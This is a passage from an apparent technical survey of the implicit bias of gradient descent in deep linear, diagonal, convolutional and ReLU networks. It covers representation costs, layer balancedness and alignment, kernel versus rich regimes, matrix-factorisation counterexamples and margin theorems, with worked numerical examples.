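| 2 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1 | 1.08 |

The predictor that uses both inputs has the smallest sum at depth 1, but from depth 2 on $(1,0)$ does. This happens because a smaller exponent makes numbers between 0 and 1 larger. For example, the entry $\tfrac{6}{13}$ contributes 0.21 to the sum at depth 1 and 0.86 at depth 10. As $L$ grows, every non-zero entry contributes almost 1, so the sum approaches the number of non-zero entries.

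The last column shows that a very deep diagonal network strongly favors sparse predictors over dense ones, but only slightly favors one sparse predictor over another. At depth 10, the sum for $(0,\tfrac32)$ is only 8% larger than for $(1,0)$. For $L>2$, $(0,\tfrac32)$ is also a local minimum, because moving a little weight $\varepsilon$ to the first coordinate adds $\varepsilon^{2/L}$ to the sum and reduces the second coordinate's term only by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small.

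In a fully connected network every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The length of a product of matrices is at most the product of their Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries), and the same inequality then gives

$$\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2\;\ge\;L\Big(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F\Big)^{2/L}\;\ge\;L\,\|w\|_2^{2/L}.$$

Suitable weights attain this bound too. Depth changes the power to which the Euclidean norm is raised but never the ranking of the predictors. At depth 10 the bound is 9.64 for the dense predictor above and 10 for the sparse one, so the dense one is still preferred.

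The third architecture is convolutional. Each hidden layer slides one filter around the input, which it treats as a ring, and the filter is as long as the input. The Fourier transform turns this convolution into coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, so a linear convolutional network is a diagonal network acting on the Fourier coefficients $\hat w$. The smallest squared weight norm that represents a predictor is therefore $L\sum_i|\hat w_i|^{2/L}$. With two inputs the coefficients are $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$. In the running example, the predictor that minimizes this norm at every depth from 2 on is $(\tfrac35,\tfrac35)$, whose second coefficient is zero. At depth 2 its $\sum_i|\hat w_i|$ is 0.85, compared with 0.98 for $(\tfrac{9}{13},\tfrac{6}{13})$ and 1.41 for $(1,0)$. All three architectures can represent every linear predictor, but minimizing the weight norm on the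 same data gives a different predictor for each.

Dai and colleagues also asked which penalties a linear network can produce. An $\ell_p$ norm or quasi-norm is possible only if $2/p$ is a whole number. Adding layers can therefore lower $p$ from 2 to 1 to $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac12$, but no linear network produces $p=1.5$ or the elastic net, a popular mixture of the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties.

### From the cheapest predictor to the trained one

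These costs describe minimisers, which gradient descent may not find. Gunasekar and colleagues also proved results about training with the exponential loss, which hold for almost all separable datasets and almost all starting points. They assumed that the loss goes to zero, that the weights converge in direction to a predictor with positive margin, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ also converges in direction. For the convolutional network they also assumed that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge.

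Under these assumptions, a fully connected network of any depth converges to the same max-margin direction as a plain linear classifier. The two-layer convolutional network converges to the predictor with the smallest $\|\hat w\|_1$ among those with margin at least 1. For deeper convolutional networks, the objective $\|\hat w\|_{2/L}$ is not convex, and the theorem guarantees only convergence to a first-order stationary point. In the diagonal example, $(0,\tfrac32)$ is such a point at depth 3 or more.

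They also showed that, for any homogeneous polynomial parameterisation, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the max-margin problem in parameter space. The problems over weights and over predictors have the same global minimisers, but a stationary point in the weights may correspond to a predictor with no special property. The fully connected and convolutional theorems therefore needed separate proofs, and diagonal networks can end at KKT points that are not optimal.

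The convolutional result also assumes filters as long as the input, while practical filters are much shorter. Gunasekar and colleagues expected shorter filters to change the bias but did not resolve that case.

### Why layers keep matching norms

The weak point of these theorems was their assumptions about convergence. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (2018), Ji and Telgarsky replaced most of these assumptions with a proof for fully connected networks, mainly using a conservation law from *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018).

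Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to layer $k$ is

$$G_k=(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top\,g^\top\,(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiply $G_{k+1}$ on the left by $W_{k+1}^\top$, and multiply $G_k$ on the right by $W_k^\top$. Both products equal $(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top g^\top(W_k\cdots W_1)^\top$, so $W_{k+1}^\top G_{k+1}=G_kW_k^\top$. Under gradient flow each layer moves by $dW_k/dt=-G_k$, and therefore

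$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}\big)=\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_kW_k^\top\big).$$

The difference between the two matrices never changes. Taking the trace shows that $\|W_{k+1}\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_F^2$ is constant too. This property, called balancedness, means that adjacent layers keep the gap in squared norm they started with, even if that gap is zero.

The proof assumes only that the loss depends on the weights through $w$. In practice the effect is largest when training starts from small weights, because then the imbalance is also small. If a two-layer network has a single unit in each layer and weights 4 and 1, its squared weights differ by 15, and gradient flow keeps that difference constant. But with an exponential-tailed loss the weights grow without bound, so the two layers become nearly equal in relative terms. When the smaller squared weight reaches 1,000, the larger is 1,015.

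A version of this law also holds in ReLU networks. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared norms of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Let $z$ be the neuron's input on a given example. Because a ReLU satisfies $z\,\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)$, both squared norms change at the same rate, $-2z\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial z$ summed over the examples. Summing over the neurons of a layer gives the statement about Frobenius norms, which also holds for convolutional layers with shared weights. The full matrix identity is stronger and requires two consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them.

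Conservation is exact under gradient flow, but finite steps break it, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) stresses. Du and colleagues showed that when a matrix is factorised into two factors, the layers stay approximately balanced if the step sizes shrink fast enough. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) builds on the conservation identity to bound how far the strengths of the layers can drift apart.

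A balanced diagonal network represents its current predictor with the smallest possible squared parameter norm, because the inequality above holds with equality when the weights are equal. But the predictor itself may still require a large norm. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a loss that does not depend on the scale of $w$. Gradient flow on such a loss never changes the parameter norm, so in a balanced diagonal network $\|w\|_{2/L}$ stays at its starting value. The exponential tail of a loss, rather than balance, pushes the weights toward small norm relative to the margin.

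### Rank-one layers that line up

Suppose that a fully connected network with one output starts exactly balanced, with $W_kW_k^\top=W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ for every $k$. Then adjacent layers have the same non-zero singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. The directions in which layer $k$ writes its output are also the directions in which layer $k+1$ reads its input. The last layer is a single row and has only one non-zero singular value. So every layer has only one, and for unit vectors $v_0,\dots,v_L$ (with $v_L=1$)

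$$W_k=s\,v_kv_{k-1}^\top,\qquad W_L\cdots W_1=s^L\,v_0^\top .$$

Each layer outputs a single direction and the next layer responds only to that direction, so no layer has weight on components that the next would discard. Layers that represent $w$ with the smallest total squared norm, $L\|w\|_2^{2/L}$, are also aligned in this way.

From an unbalanced start the layers only approach this form. Ji and Telgarsky proved that for every layer

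$$\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2\le D,$$

where $\|W_k\|_2$ is the largest singular value and $D$ depends only on the initial weights. If $D=10$ and a layer has grown to a squared norm of 1,000, at least 99% of that squared norm lies in one singular direction. A similar bound forces the leading directions of neighbouring layers to line up as the norms grow.

Alignment also helps to prove that the loss goes to zero. If large layers were not aligned, their product could be small, and the gradient could approach zero while the loss was still positive. Large aligned layers have a large product, so this cannot happen. The proof assumes a starting point where the gradient is not zero and the average loss is no higher than that of the zero predictor. With the logistic or exponential loss, the direction of $w$ then converges to the maximum-margin direction for almost all datasets whose support vectors span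 the input space. Similar results hold for gradient descent with suitably decreasing step sizes, except that convergence to the maximum-margin direction is proved only for the logistic loss.

*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) removed the condition on the support vectors. Ji and Telgarsky proved directional convergence for a broad class of homogeneous networks, then derived the linear case with a short calculation. Their theorem assumes that the initial weights have a total loss below that of a single example with score zero, which means that the network already classifies every example correctly. This is a minor restriction for linear networks, because the 2018 theorem shows that gradient flow reaches such weights. Vardi and colleagues later showed that the weights themselves, and not only their product, converge to a global optimum of the max-margin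 problem.

In a fully connected linear network with one output, the trained predictor therefore has the same direction as the minimum-norm predictor, and this direction doesn't depend on depth.

### Several outputs

Depth does matter in a fully connected network once it has several outputs. The function is now a matrix $A=W_L\cdots W_1$ with singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$. If the layers are balanced, they all share the same singular values $s_i$, the product has $\sigma_i=s_i^L$, and the squared parameter norm is $L\sum_is_i^2=L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$. Dai and colleagues proved that no other choice of weights does better:

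$$R(A)=L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L},$$

provided that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions. This is the diagonal cost again, with singular values in place of coordinates. The corresponding quasi-norm carries the name Schatten-$2/L$. With one output there is a single singular value, $\|w\|_2$, so there is nothing for depth to reorder. Gunasekar and colleagues had suspected in 2018 that several outputs would produce a penalty of this type.

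At depth 1 the cost is the squared Frobenius norm, and at depth 2 it is twice the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Compare a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 to a rank-one matrix with the single singular value 1.8. At depth 1 the costs are 2 and 3.24. At depth 2 the sums are 2 and 1.8, so the rank-one matrix is cheaper, and at depth 4 its advantage grows to 2 against 1.34. As $L$ increases, the sum tends to the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank. (How it approaches the rank in powers of $1/L$ matters for nonlinear networks.)

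It has been hard to settle whether training finds matrices with low Schatten quasi-norms in matrix factorisation, where the loss is usually a squared error. A low quasi-norm can still be useful when it occurs. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the test error of linear networks in terms of the Schatten quasi-norms of their weight matrices.

Skip connections combine paths of different depths, which have different representation costs. Suppose a network represents a number $a$ as the sum of a path with one weight and a path with three. The representation cost is $a^2$ using only the short path and $3|a|^{2/3}$ using only the long one. These are 0.01 and 0.65 for $a=0.1$, and 100 and 13.9 for $a=10$. Dai and colleagues proved that in linear residual networks generally, the shallowest path determines the cost of very small functions and the deepest path determines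 that of very large ones. Because these networks are not homogeneous, Dai and colleagues relate the result mainly to explicit weight decay. In the limit of infinite depth, *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) finds that the representation cost of linear residual networks lies between the nuclear norm and the rank. Its position between them depends on how heavily the penalty weights the first and last layers relative to the residual layers.

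### How low the training loss has to go

All the theorems about classification so far describe training that never stops. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, asked how long training must run before the predicted bias becomes visible. They used diagonal networks of depth $L$ in the form

$$w_i=u_i^L-v_i^L,\qquad u_i(0)=v_i(0)=\alpha .$$

All layers here share the same weights. This is not a restriction if the layers start with equal weights, because gradient flow keeps them equal. The second set of weights, $v$, allows the predictor to have negative entries and makes it start at zero for every starting scale $\alpha$.

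Two known results seemed to conflict. When $\alpha$ is very large, the weights barely move relative to their size, so the network behaves like its linearisation at the start, and the bias in this kernel regime is toward the Euclidean maximum margin. But the theorems for exponential-tailed losses imply that for any finite $\alpha$ the final direction is that of the rich regime. In the rich regime the features change substantially and, for depth 2, the bias is toward small $\|w\|_1$. Moroshko and colleagues resolved the conflict by tracking the training loss $\epsilon$ at which training stops.

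The linearisation is accurate while the weights have moved by much less than $\alpha$, which means the entries of $w$ are much smaller than $\alpha^L$. A loss of $\epsilon$ requires scores of about $\log(1/\epsilon)$. By this rough argument, the kernel regime should end when $\log(1/\epsilon)$ becomes comparable to $\alpha^L$, and they proved this in the limit of large $\alpha$.

The running example shows the transition exactly. Take depth 2 and the exponential loss. If $g$ is the negative gradient with respect to $w$, gradient flow gives $du_i/dt=2u_ig_i$ and $dv_i/dt=-2v_ig_i$, so $u_i$ grows exponentially in the accumulated gradient and $v_i$ shrinks at the same rate. With one example that accumulated gradient is always a multiple of $(1,\tfrac23)$, and so

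$$w_1=2\alpha^2\sinh a,\qquad w_2=2\alpha^2\sinh\tfrac{2a}{3},$$

where $a$ increases from zero during training. For small $a$ the hyperbolic sine is nearly linear and $w_2/w_1$ is close to $\tfrac23$, the Euclidean max-margin direction. For large $a$ the ratio falls like $e^{-a/3}$ and $w$ turns toward $(1,0)$.

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | $w_2/w_1$ when the loss is $10^{-4}$ | Loss at which $w_2/w_1$ reaches 0.1 |
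|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.000023 |
| 1 | 0.49 | about $10^{-463}$ |
| 10 | 0.67 | about $10^{-46{,}000}$ |

For comparison, the long CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues ended at a loss of 0.00003. At that loss, the diagonal network initialized at 0.1 is almost sparse, while the one initialized at 10 is still in the Euclidean direction. The network initialized at 1 is in between, and neither limiting theorem describes it.

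Moroshko and colleagues found equally extreme numbers in simulations with three data points in three dimensions. Starting from $\alpha=1$, the loss had to fall to about $10^{-434}$ before the solution came close to the asymptotic direction. The loss had to reach about $10^{-8700}$ for the solution to even start leaving the kernel regime when $\alpha=100$.

They also described the intermediate regime, where $\log(1/\epsilon)$ equals $\alpha^L/\mu$ and $\alpha$ is large. There the predictor maximises the margin relative to a penalty that changes gradually from the Euclidean norm to the $\ell_1$ norm as $\mu$ falls. This holds only if the examples outside the final set of support vectors stay clear of the margin along the way. In some simulations this condition failed and the optimisation path left the predicted curve. At depth 3, for instance, the path first went to the Euclidean solution,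 followed the curve for a while, and then turned toward the $\ell_{2/3}$ solution.

At equal $\alpha^L$, greater depth makes the rich regime easier to reach. To come within $\delta$ of the $\ell_1$ solution, $\log(1/\epsilon)$ must be about $\alpha^2$ times an exponential in $1/\delta$ at depth 2, but only $\alpha^L$ times a polynomial in $1/\delta$ at greater depth. In the running example with $\alpha=1$, a network of depth 3 reaches the ratio 0.1 at a loss of about $10^{-39}$ instead of $10^{-463}$, which is still far smaller than ordinary training reaches. If $\alpha$ is fixed above 1, $\alpha^L$ grows with depth and counteracts the improvement.

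A small starting scale is the more effective remedy, but it slows early training. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle, so the gradient vanishes there, and Moroshko and colleagues cite a result by Shamir that leaving such a region can take time exponential in the depth. The loss is also a poor indicator of accuracy in this phase. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) points out that a deep linear network can classify every training example correctly while its weights are still tiny, and that its accuracy can then change while the loss hardly moves.

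Diagonal linear networks are far simpler than the networks used in practice, but they share some of their dynamics with ReLU networks. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the training of a ReLU network with one hidden layer into changes in the direction of each neuron's incoming weights and changes in the magnitudes of the two layers. The magnitudes follow the same equations as a diagonal linear network. The starting scale should therefore matter for ReLU classifiers too, although the delays may be longer or shorter than those calculated here.

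## 2017 to 2026: regression, minimum norm and the starting scale

With an exponential-tailed loss, the influence of the starting point fades as the weights grow. The squared loss, however, can reach zero at finite weights, and if gradient flow converges to such a point, the solution can still depend on where training started. A linear model can avoid this dependence by starting at zero. A network of depth 2 or more cannot start there because its gradient would be zero, so the scale of its starting weights helps determine which solution training reaches.

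### The starting scale in diagonal networks

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out for the diagonal network $w_i=u_i^L-v_i^L$ that Moroshko and colleagues also studied, again with all weights starting at $\alpha$. A large $\alpha$ leads to the kernel regime, in which the network stays close to its linearisation at the start,

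$$f(\theta;x)\approx f(\theta_0;x)+\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0;x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is a linear model with $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0;x)$ in place of the input. Training then finds the exact fit nearest to $\theta_0$, as in linear regression. In this network the new inputs have inner products proportional to $x\cdot x'$, so the result is the predictor with the smallest Euclidean norm. A small $\alpha$ leads to the rich regime, in which these new inputs change during training.

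At depth 2 the selected solution has an exact description for every $\alpha$. As with the exponential loss, gradient flow gives $w_i=2\alpha^2\sinh a_i$, where the vector $a$ accumulates gradient steps and is therefore a combination of the inputs, $a=X^\top\nu$. Inverting the formula gives $a_i=\operatorname{arcsinh}(w_i/2\alpha^2)$. If some convex penalty $Q_\alpha$ has exactly these partial derivatives, then $\nabla Q_\alpha(w)=X^\top\nu$ and $Xw=y$ are the KKT conditions for minimising $Q_\alpha$ among all exact fits. Integration yields that penalty:

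$$Q_\alpha(w)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2 .$$

If training reaches zero loss, it selects the exact fit with the smallest $Q_\alpha$. For small $z$, $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, so a large $\alpha$ gives the squared Euclidean norm. For large $z$, $q(z)$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$, and $Q_\alpha$ becomes nearly proportional to $\|w\|_1$ as $\alpha$ shrinks.

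In the running example, with input $(1,\tfrac23)$ and target 1, the formula gives these solutions.

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A network that starts at $\alpha=1$ and trains with the squared loss stops permanently at $(0.69,0.46)$, whereas with the exponential loss it would still eventually turn toward the sparse direction $(1,0)$.

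Woodworth and colleagues show that a polynomially large $\alpha$ is enough to approximate the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm well, whereas approximating the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm can require an exponentially small $\alpha$. This happens when a dense solution has an $\ell_1$ norm almost as small as the sparse one's. With the input changed to $(1,0.95)$, the sparse solution is still $(1,0)$, but $\alpha$ must fall to about $3\times10^{-10}$ before $w_2$ drops to 0.1.

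Depth makes this much easier. At depth 3, an $\alpha$ of about 0.04 is small enough for the same $w_2$, and Woodworth and colleagues prove that a polynomially small scale is enough from depth 3 on. As the starting scale shrinks to zero, training approaches the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm at every depth from 2 up. Minimising the parameter norm of the same network at depth $L$ would instead minimise $\|w\|_{2/L}$, so in regression the two solutions can differ once the depth exceeds 2.

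They can differ at depth 2 as well, if the starting parameters are not tiny. In a linear model, gradient flow finds the exact fit whose parameters lie nearest to the starting parameters. Woodworth and colleagues computed the penalty that this rule would imply at depth 2. It agrees with $Q_\alpha$ in both limits but differs from it in between, and it approaches the $\ell_1$ norm at a polynomial rate in $\alpha$.

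In the kernel regime, training also puts more weight on coordinates that started larger, because if coordinate $i$ starts at $\alpha c_i$, the penalty becomes $\sum_i w_i^2/c_i^2$ up to a constant. This effect disappears as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The calculation assumes that the layers start balanced. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that a strong enough imbalance between the layers keeps a diagonal network near the kernel regime even when the scale is very small.

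Increasing the width can also put a network in the kernel regime, even if its outputs start small. In a product $UV^\top$ of two random matrices with inner dimension $k$, the terms summed in each entry partly cancel. The terms summed in the diagonal entries of $UU^\top$ and $VV^\top$ do not, so these entries are larger by a factor of about $\sqrt k$, and they also govern the dynamics. If the product has entries near 0.1 and $k=10{,}000$, the relevant scale is about 10.

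The choice of regime affects test error. When the true predictor has $r$ non-zero entries out of $d$, the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm recovers it from about $r\log d$ examples, while the one with the smallest Euclidean norm needs about $d$. A smaller initial scale therefore gives better accuracy on such problems, but it slows early training. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest scale at which the model still generalises, and report that standard initialisations of deep nonlinear networks lie close to the edge of the kernel regime.

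### Matrix factorisation: small norm or low rank?

The corresponding question for fully connected linear networks has been studied for longer. Matrix completion is the task of filling in an unknown matrix from some of its entries. One method writes the matrix as a product $A=W_2W_1$, with factors large enough to allow any rank, and fits the known entries by gradient descent. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) conjectures that gradient descent with small enough steps and a start close enough to zero finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The representation cost at depth 2 is twice the nuclear norm, so the conjecture is in effect that training minimises the parameter norm.

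The first support for the nuclear norm conjecture was a proof for the special case where the measurement matrices commute, which reduces the problem to something like a diagonal network. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended this proof to every depth and found that the limit minimizes the nuclear norm each time, never the Schatten-$2/L$ quasi-norm. They also constructed problems where the limit is the diagonal matrix with entries $1,1,0,\dots,0$, but the matrix still fits the data if a small $\varepsilon$ is placed in the two off-diagonal positions next to the ones. That change turns the two singular values of 1 into $1+\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. The nuclear norm stays at 2, but every Schatten quasi-norm with exponent below 1 falls, so the limit is not even a local minimum of those quasi-norms.

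Their experiments suggested otherwise. On random $100\times100$ matrices of rank 5 and 10 with few known entries, factorisations of depth 3 and 4 recovered the missing entries much better than depth 2. All three depths did better than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and found solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank. With many known entries the difference vanished, because the matrix with the lowest rank is then also the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

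Arora and colleagues explained the effect of depth through the growth of the singular values $\sigma_r$ of the product. In balanced layers $\sigma_r=s_r^L$, where $s_r$ is the singular value they share. Write $g_r$ for the component of the negative gradient along the $r$-th singular direction. The chain rule gives $ds_r/dt=s_r^{L-1}g_r$, and so

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=L\,s_r^{L-1}\frac{ds_r}{dt}=L\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/L}\,g_r .$$

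At depth 1 the exponent is zero, so the size of a singular value has no effect on its growth. From depth 2 on, large singular values grow faster than small ones, and the advantage increases with depth. If two singular values start at 0.02 and 0.01 under the same constant $g_r$, then when the larger reaches 1, the smaller has reached 0.99 at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 0.13 at depth 3 and 0.065 at depth 4. If the leading direction can fit the data by then, the others stop growing while still small.

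This picture suggests that training from a tiny start is greedy, meaning that it searches rank-one matrices first and raises the rank only if none of them fit. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) uses this idea to refute the nuclear-norm conjecture with a $4\times4$ matrix that has six known entries, each equal to 1 or 100. The smallest possible nuclear norm for a completion is 400, achieved by a rank-2 matrix with entries 1 and 100. The vector $v=(1,100,1,100)$ gives a rank-one completion $vv^\top$, which has 10,000 in some of the unknown positions and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from an infinitesimal start converges to this rank-one matrix.

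An even starker example comes from Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. They take a $2\times2$ matrix with three known entries,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and leave $x$ free. Every completion has determinant $-1$, so its rank is 2. At $x=0$ both singular values are 1 and all Schatten norms are at their minimum. At $x=10$ they are about 10.1 and 0.1, which is much closer to rank one.

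Gradient flow sometimes cannot reach any of these completions. At depth 2 or more, the rate above shrinks along with the singular value, so no singular value reaches zero in finite time and the determinant of the product never changes sign. If the determinant starts positive, $A_{11}A_{22}$ must stay above $A_{12}A_{21}$. As the loss falls, $A_{12}A_{21}$ approaches 1 and $A_{22}$ approaches 0, so $A_{11}$ must diverge. At a loss of 0.00005, for example, $|A_{11}|$ is at least 98. Razin and Cohen prove that with probability at least one half over a random balanced start, every norm and quasi-norm goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while the effective rank falls toward 1.

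These counterexamples show that training does not always minimise a norm of the product matrix, but they do not prove that it always minimises rank. They also rely on sets of known entries chosen so that rank and norm conflict.

### A single ReLU neuron

In ReLU regression, gradient descent keeps a simple bias toward small-norm weights as long as the trained part of the network is linear. *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (2023) shows that, in wide networks with a random, frozen first layer, gradient descent on the last layer has the same regularising effect as an explicit squared-norm penalty. When the weights inside the ReLU are also trained, this simple description can fail even for a single neuron.

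Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study a single neuron $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ trained by gradient flow from $w=0$ (they set the slope of the ReLU at zero to 1 so that training can start). For a strictly increasing activation such as the leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small positive slope, an exact fit requires $w\cdot x_n=\sigma^{-1}(y_n)$ for every example. These constraints are linear, so if training reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest norm. But a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so an example with target 0 only requires $w\cdot x_n\le0$, and it affects the weights only while the neuron is active on it.

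Their counterexample has inputs $(3,-1,0)$, $(4,2,0)$ and $(0,\gamma,\gamma)$, with targets 16, 18 and 0. The first two examples fix $w_1=5$ and $w_2=-1$, and any $w_3\le0$ fits the third, so the minimum-norm solution has $w_3=0$. Early in training $w_2$ is positive, so the neuron is active on the third example and the gradient lowers $w_3$ to reduce the unwanted output. Later $w_2$ turns negative and the neuron becomes inactive on the third example, so $w_3$ stops changing. It ends near $-0.04$ for $\gamma=1$, $-0.11$ for $\gamma=2$ and $-0.21$ for $\gamma=5$.

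This small residue rules out every exact penalty. Suppose a single function $\mathcal R(w)$ existed such that, on every dataset where training reaches zero loss, the solution minimised $\mathcal R$ among the exact fits. All the end points above fit all of these datasets, so $\mathcal R$ must have the same value at each of them. Rotating or rescaling the data rotates or rescales the solutions, so adding to any $w$ a perpendicular vector of a certain relative length leaves $\mathcal R$ unchanged. Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach a common third vector this way, so $\mathcal R$ depends only on length. Each such step also lengthens the vector, which together with the minimum condition implies that $\mathcal R$ is constant except possibly at zero.

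The same work also shows that if training converges to zero loss, its solution has norm at most $2\|w^*\|$, where $w^*$ is the exact fit of smallest norm. Because the ReLU never decreases, $\sigma(w\cdot x_n)-\sigma(w^*\cdot x_n)$ and $w\cdot x_n-w^*\cdot x_n$ never have opposite signs, so the distance from $w(t)$ to $w^*$ never grows. That distance starts at $\|w^*\|$, and the bound follows from the triangle inequality. In the counterexample, the solution's norm exceeds the minimum by less than 0.1%, even for $\gamma=5$, so minimum norm is a very good approximation there, though not exact.

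For a network with one hidden neuron, $v\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, Vardi and Shamir argue that balancedness is the only implicit bias that can be written as a function of the parameters. This argument relies on an assumption about the limit of very small initialization, which they support with experiments. None of these results rules out a penalty that also depends on the dataset, and Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for one that depends on it in a simple way.

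### Orthogonal and nearly orthogonal inputs

The counterexample depends on interaction between examples, because training on the second input raises the neuron's response to the third. If all inputs are orthogonal, a gradient step on one example leaves the neuron's response to the others unchanged. Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in this case, gradient flow from a small initialization takes a two-layer ReLU network exactly to the minimum-norm solution.

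Random inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, ask how much of the exact result still holds for such inputs. They train either one neuron with a positive output sign or two with opposite signs, and keep the signs fixed. The effective dimension of the data must exceed a multiple of $n^2$ for $n$ examples, and the initial weights must be small and make every neuron active on every example. After one step, the positive neuron is active exactly on the examples with positive targets. With high probability this never changes, so training from then on is ordinary linear regression on those examples.

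The solution is close to the minimum-norm one but generally not equal to it. For labels of bounded size, the distance between them is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\|\lambda\|_1}},$$

where $\|\lambda\|_1$ is the sum of the variances of the inputs in all directions, or simply $d$ if each of $d$ directions has variance 1. Lai and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds. More precisely, the error of the positive neuron depends on the number of negative examples, and it is zero if there are none. With two neurons of opposite sign, at least one of them always misses its target.

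The distance shrinks as the dimension grows, but so does the minimum norm, so the distance relative to that norm need not shrink. One example is a single positive neuron trained on two orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt d$ with targets 1 and $-1$. The best it can do is output 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and the minimum-norm weight vector that does this has coordinates $(1,0)/\sqrt d$ along the two inputs. If gradient descent starts close to zero with both examples active and uses step size $\tfrac{1}{2d}$, the first step takes the coordinates to about $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)/\sqrt d$. The second example is now inactive, so its coordinate stays there while the first continues to $1/\sqrt d$. The final distance from the minimum-norm solution is half the minimum norm in every dimension. Under gradient flow the second coordinate would have stopped at zero, so this error comes entirely from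 the finite step size.

The all-active start is restrictive because a single neuron started at random may be inactive on an example with a positive target. In simulations by Lai and colleagues, the neuron stayed inactive on such an example, and training ended in a local minimum with positive loss. They extend their results to more neurons only if different neurons start out active on separate sets of examples.

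### Noise and very wide networks

Adding noise to training can remove the need for these conditions on the data, but it changes the problem being studied. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee show that random label noise leads SGD to a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) study two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width on arbitrary regression data, with weight decay and Gaussian noise added to every step. Training then minimises the squared error plus the weight penalty, minus an entropy term proportional to the noise level.

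As the noise goes to zero, any limiting function is piecewise linear. If the distribution of the weights also converges in a suitable sense, the neurons' incoming weights and biases lie along at most $2P-1$ directions, where $P$ is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups. For ten distinct points on a line, $P$ is 10, so 19 neurons could represent the limiting function even though the network is infinitely wide.

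A small number of directions is not evidence of minimum norm, even though Liang and colleagues point to earlier work in which minimum-norm exact fits obey almost the same bound, $2P$. Their proof requires weight decay that stays above zero in the limit, so the network need not fit the data exactly, and the objective already favors small weights. Without a penalty, the proofs that a network with trainable ReLUs ends at or near the minimum-norm solution require small initial weights and inputs that barely interact. The factor-of-two bound holds for general data, but it covers only one neuron and assumes that training reaches zero loss.

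## 2019 to 2020: the margin theorem for deep ReLU networks

Up to 2018, the theory for classification with ReLU networks covered only a single trained layer. In 2019, Lyu and Li extended it to networks whose layers all train together, assuming little about the network beyond homogeneity. They prove that a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough.

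### What the theorem assumes

The network must be homogeneous of some order $L$, which for a ReLU network without biases is its depth. Biases in the first layer are allowed, because they scale together with that layer's weights. The loss must have an exponential tail, as the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses do. The output must depend on the weights regularly enough for the chain rule to hold along the training path, which is true of practically every architecture in use. At some time $t_0$, the total training loss must be below the loss of a single example with score zero, which is 1 for the exponential loss and $\log 2\approx0.69$ for the logistic loss.

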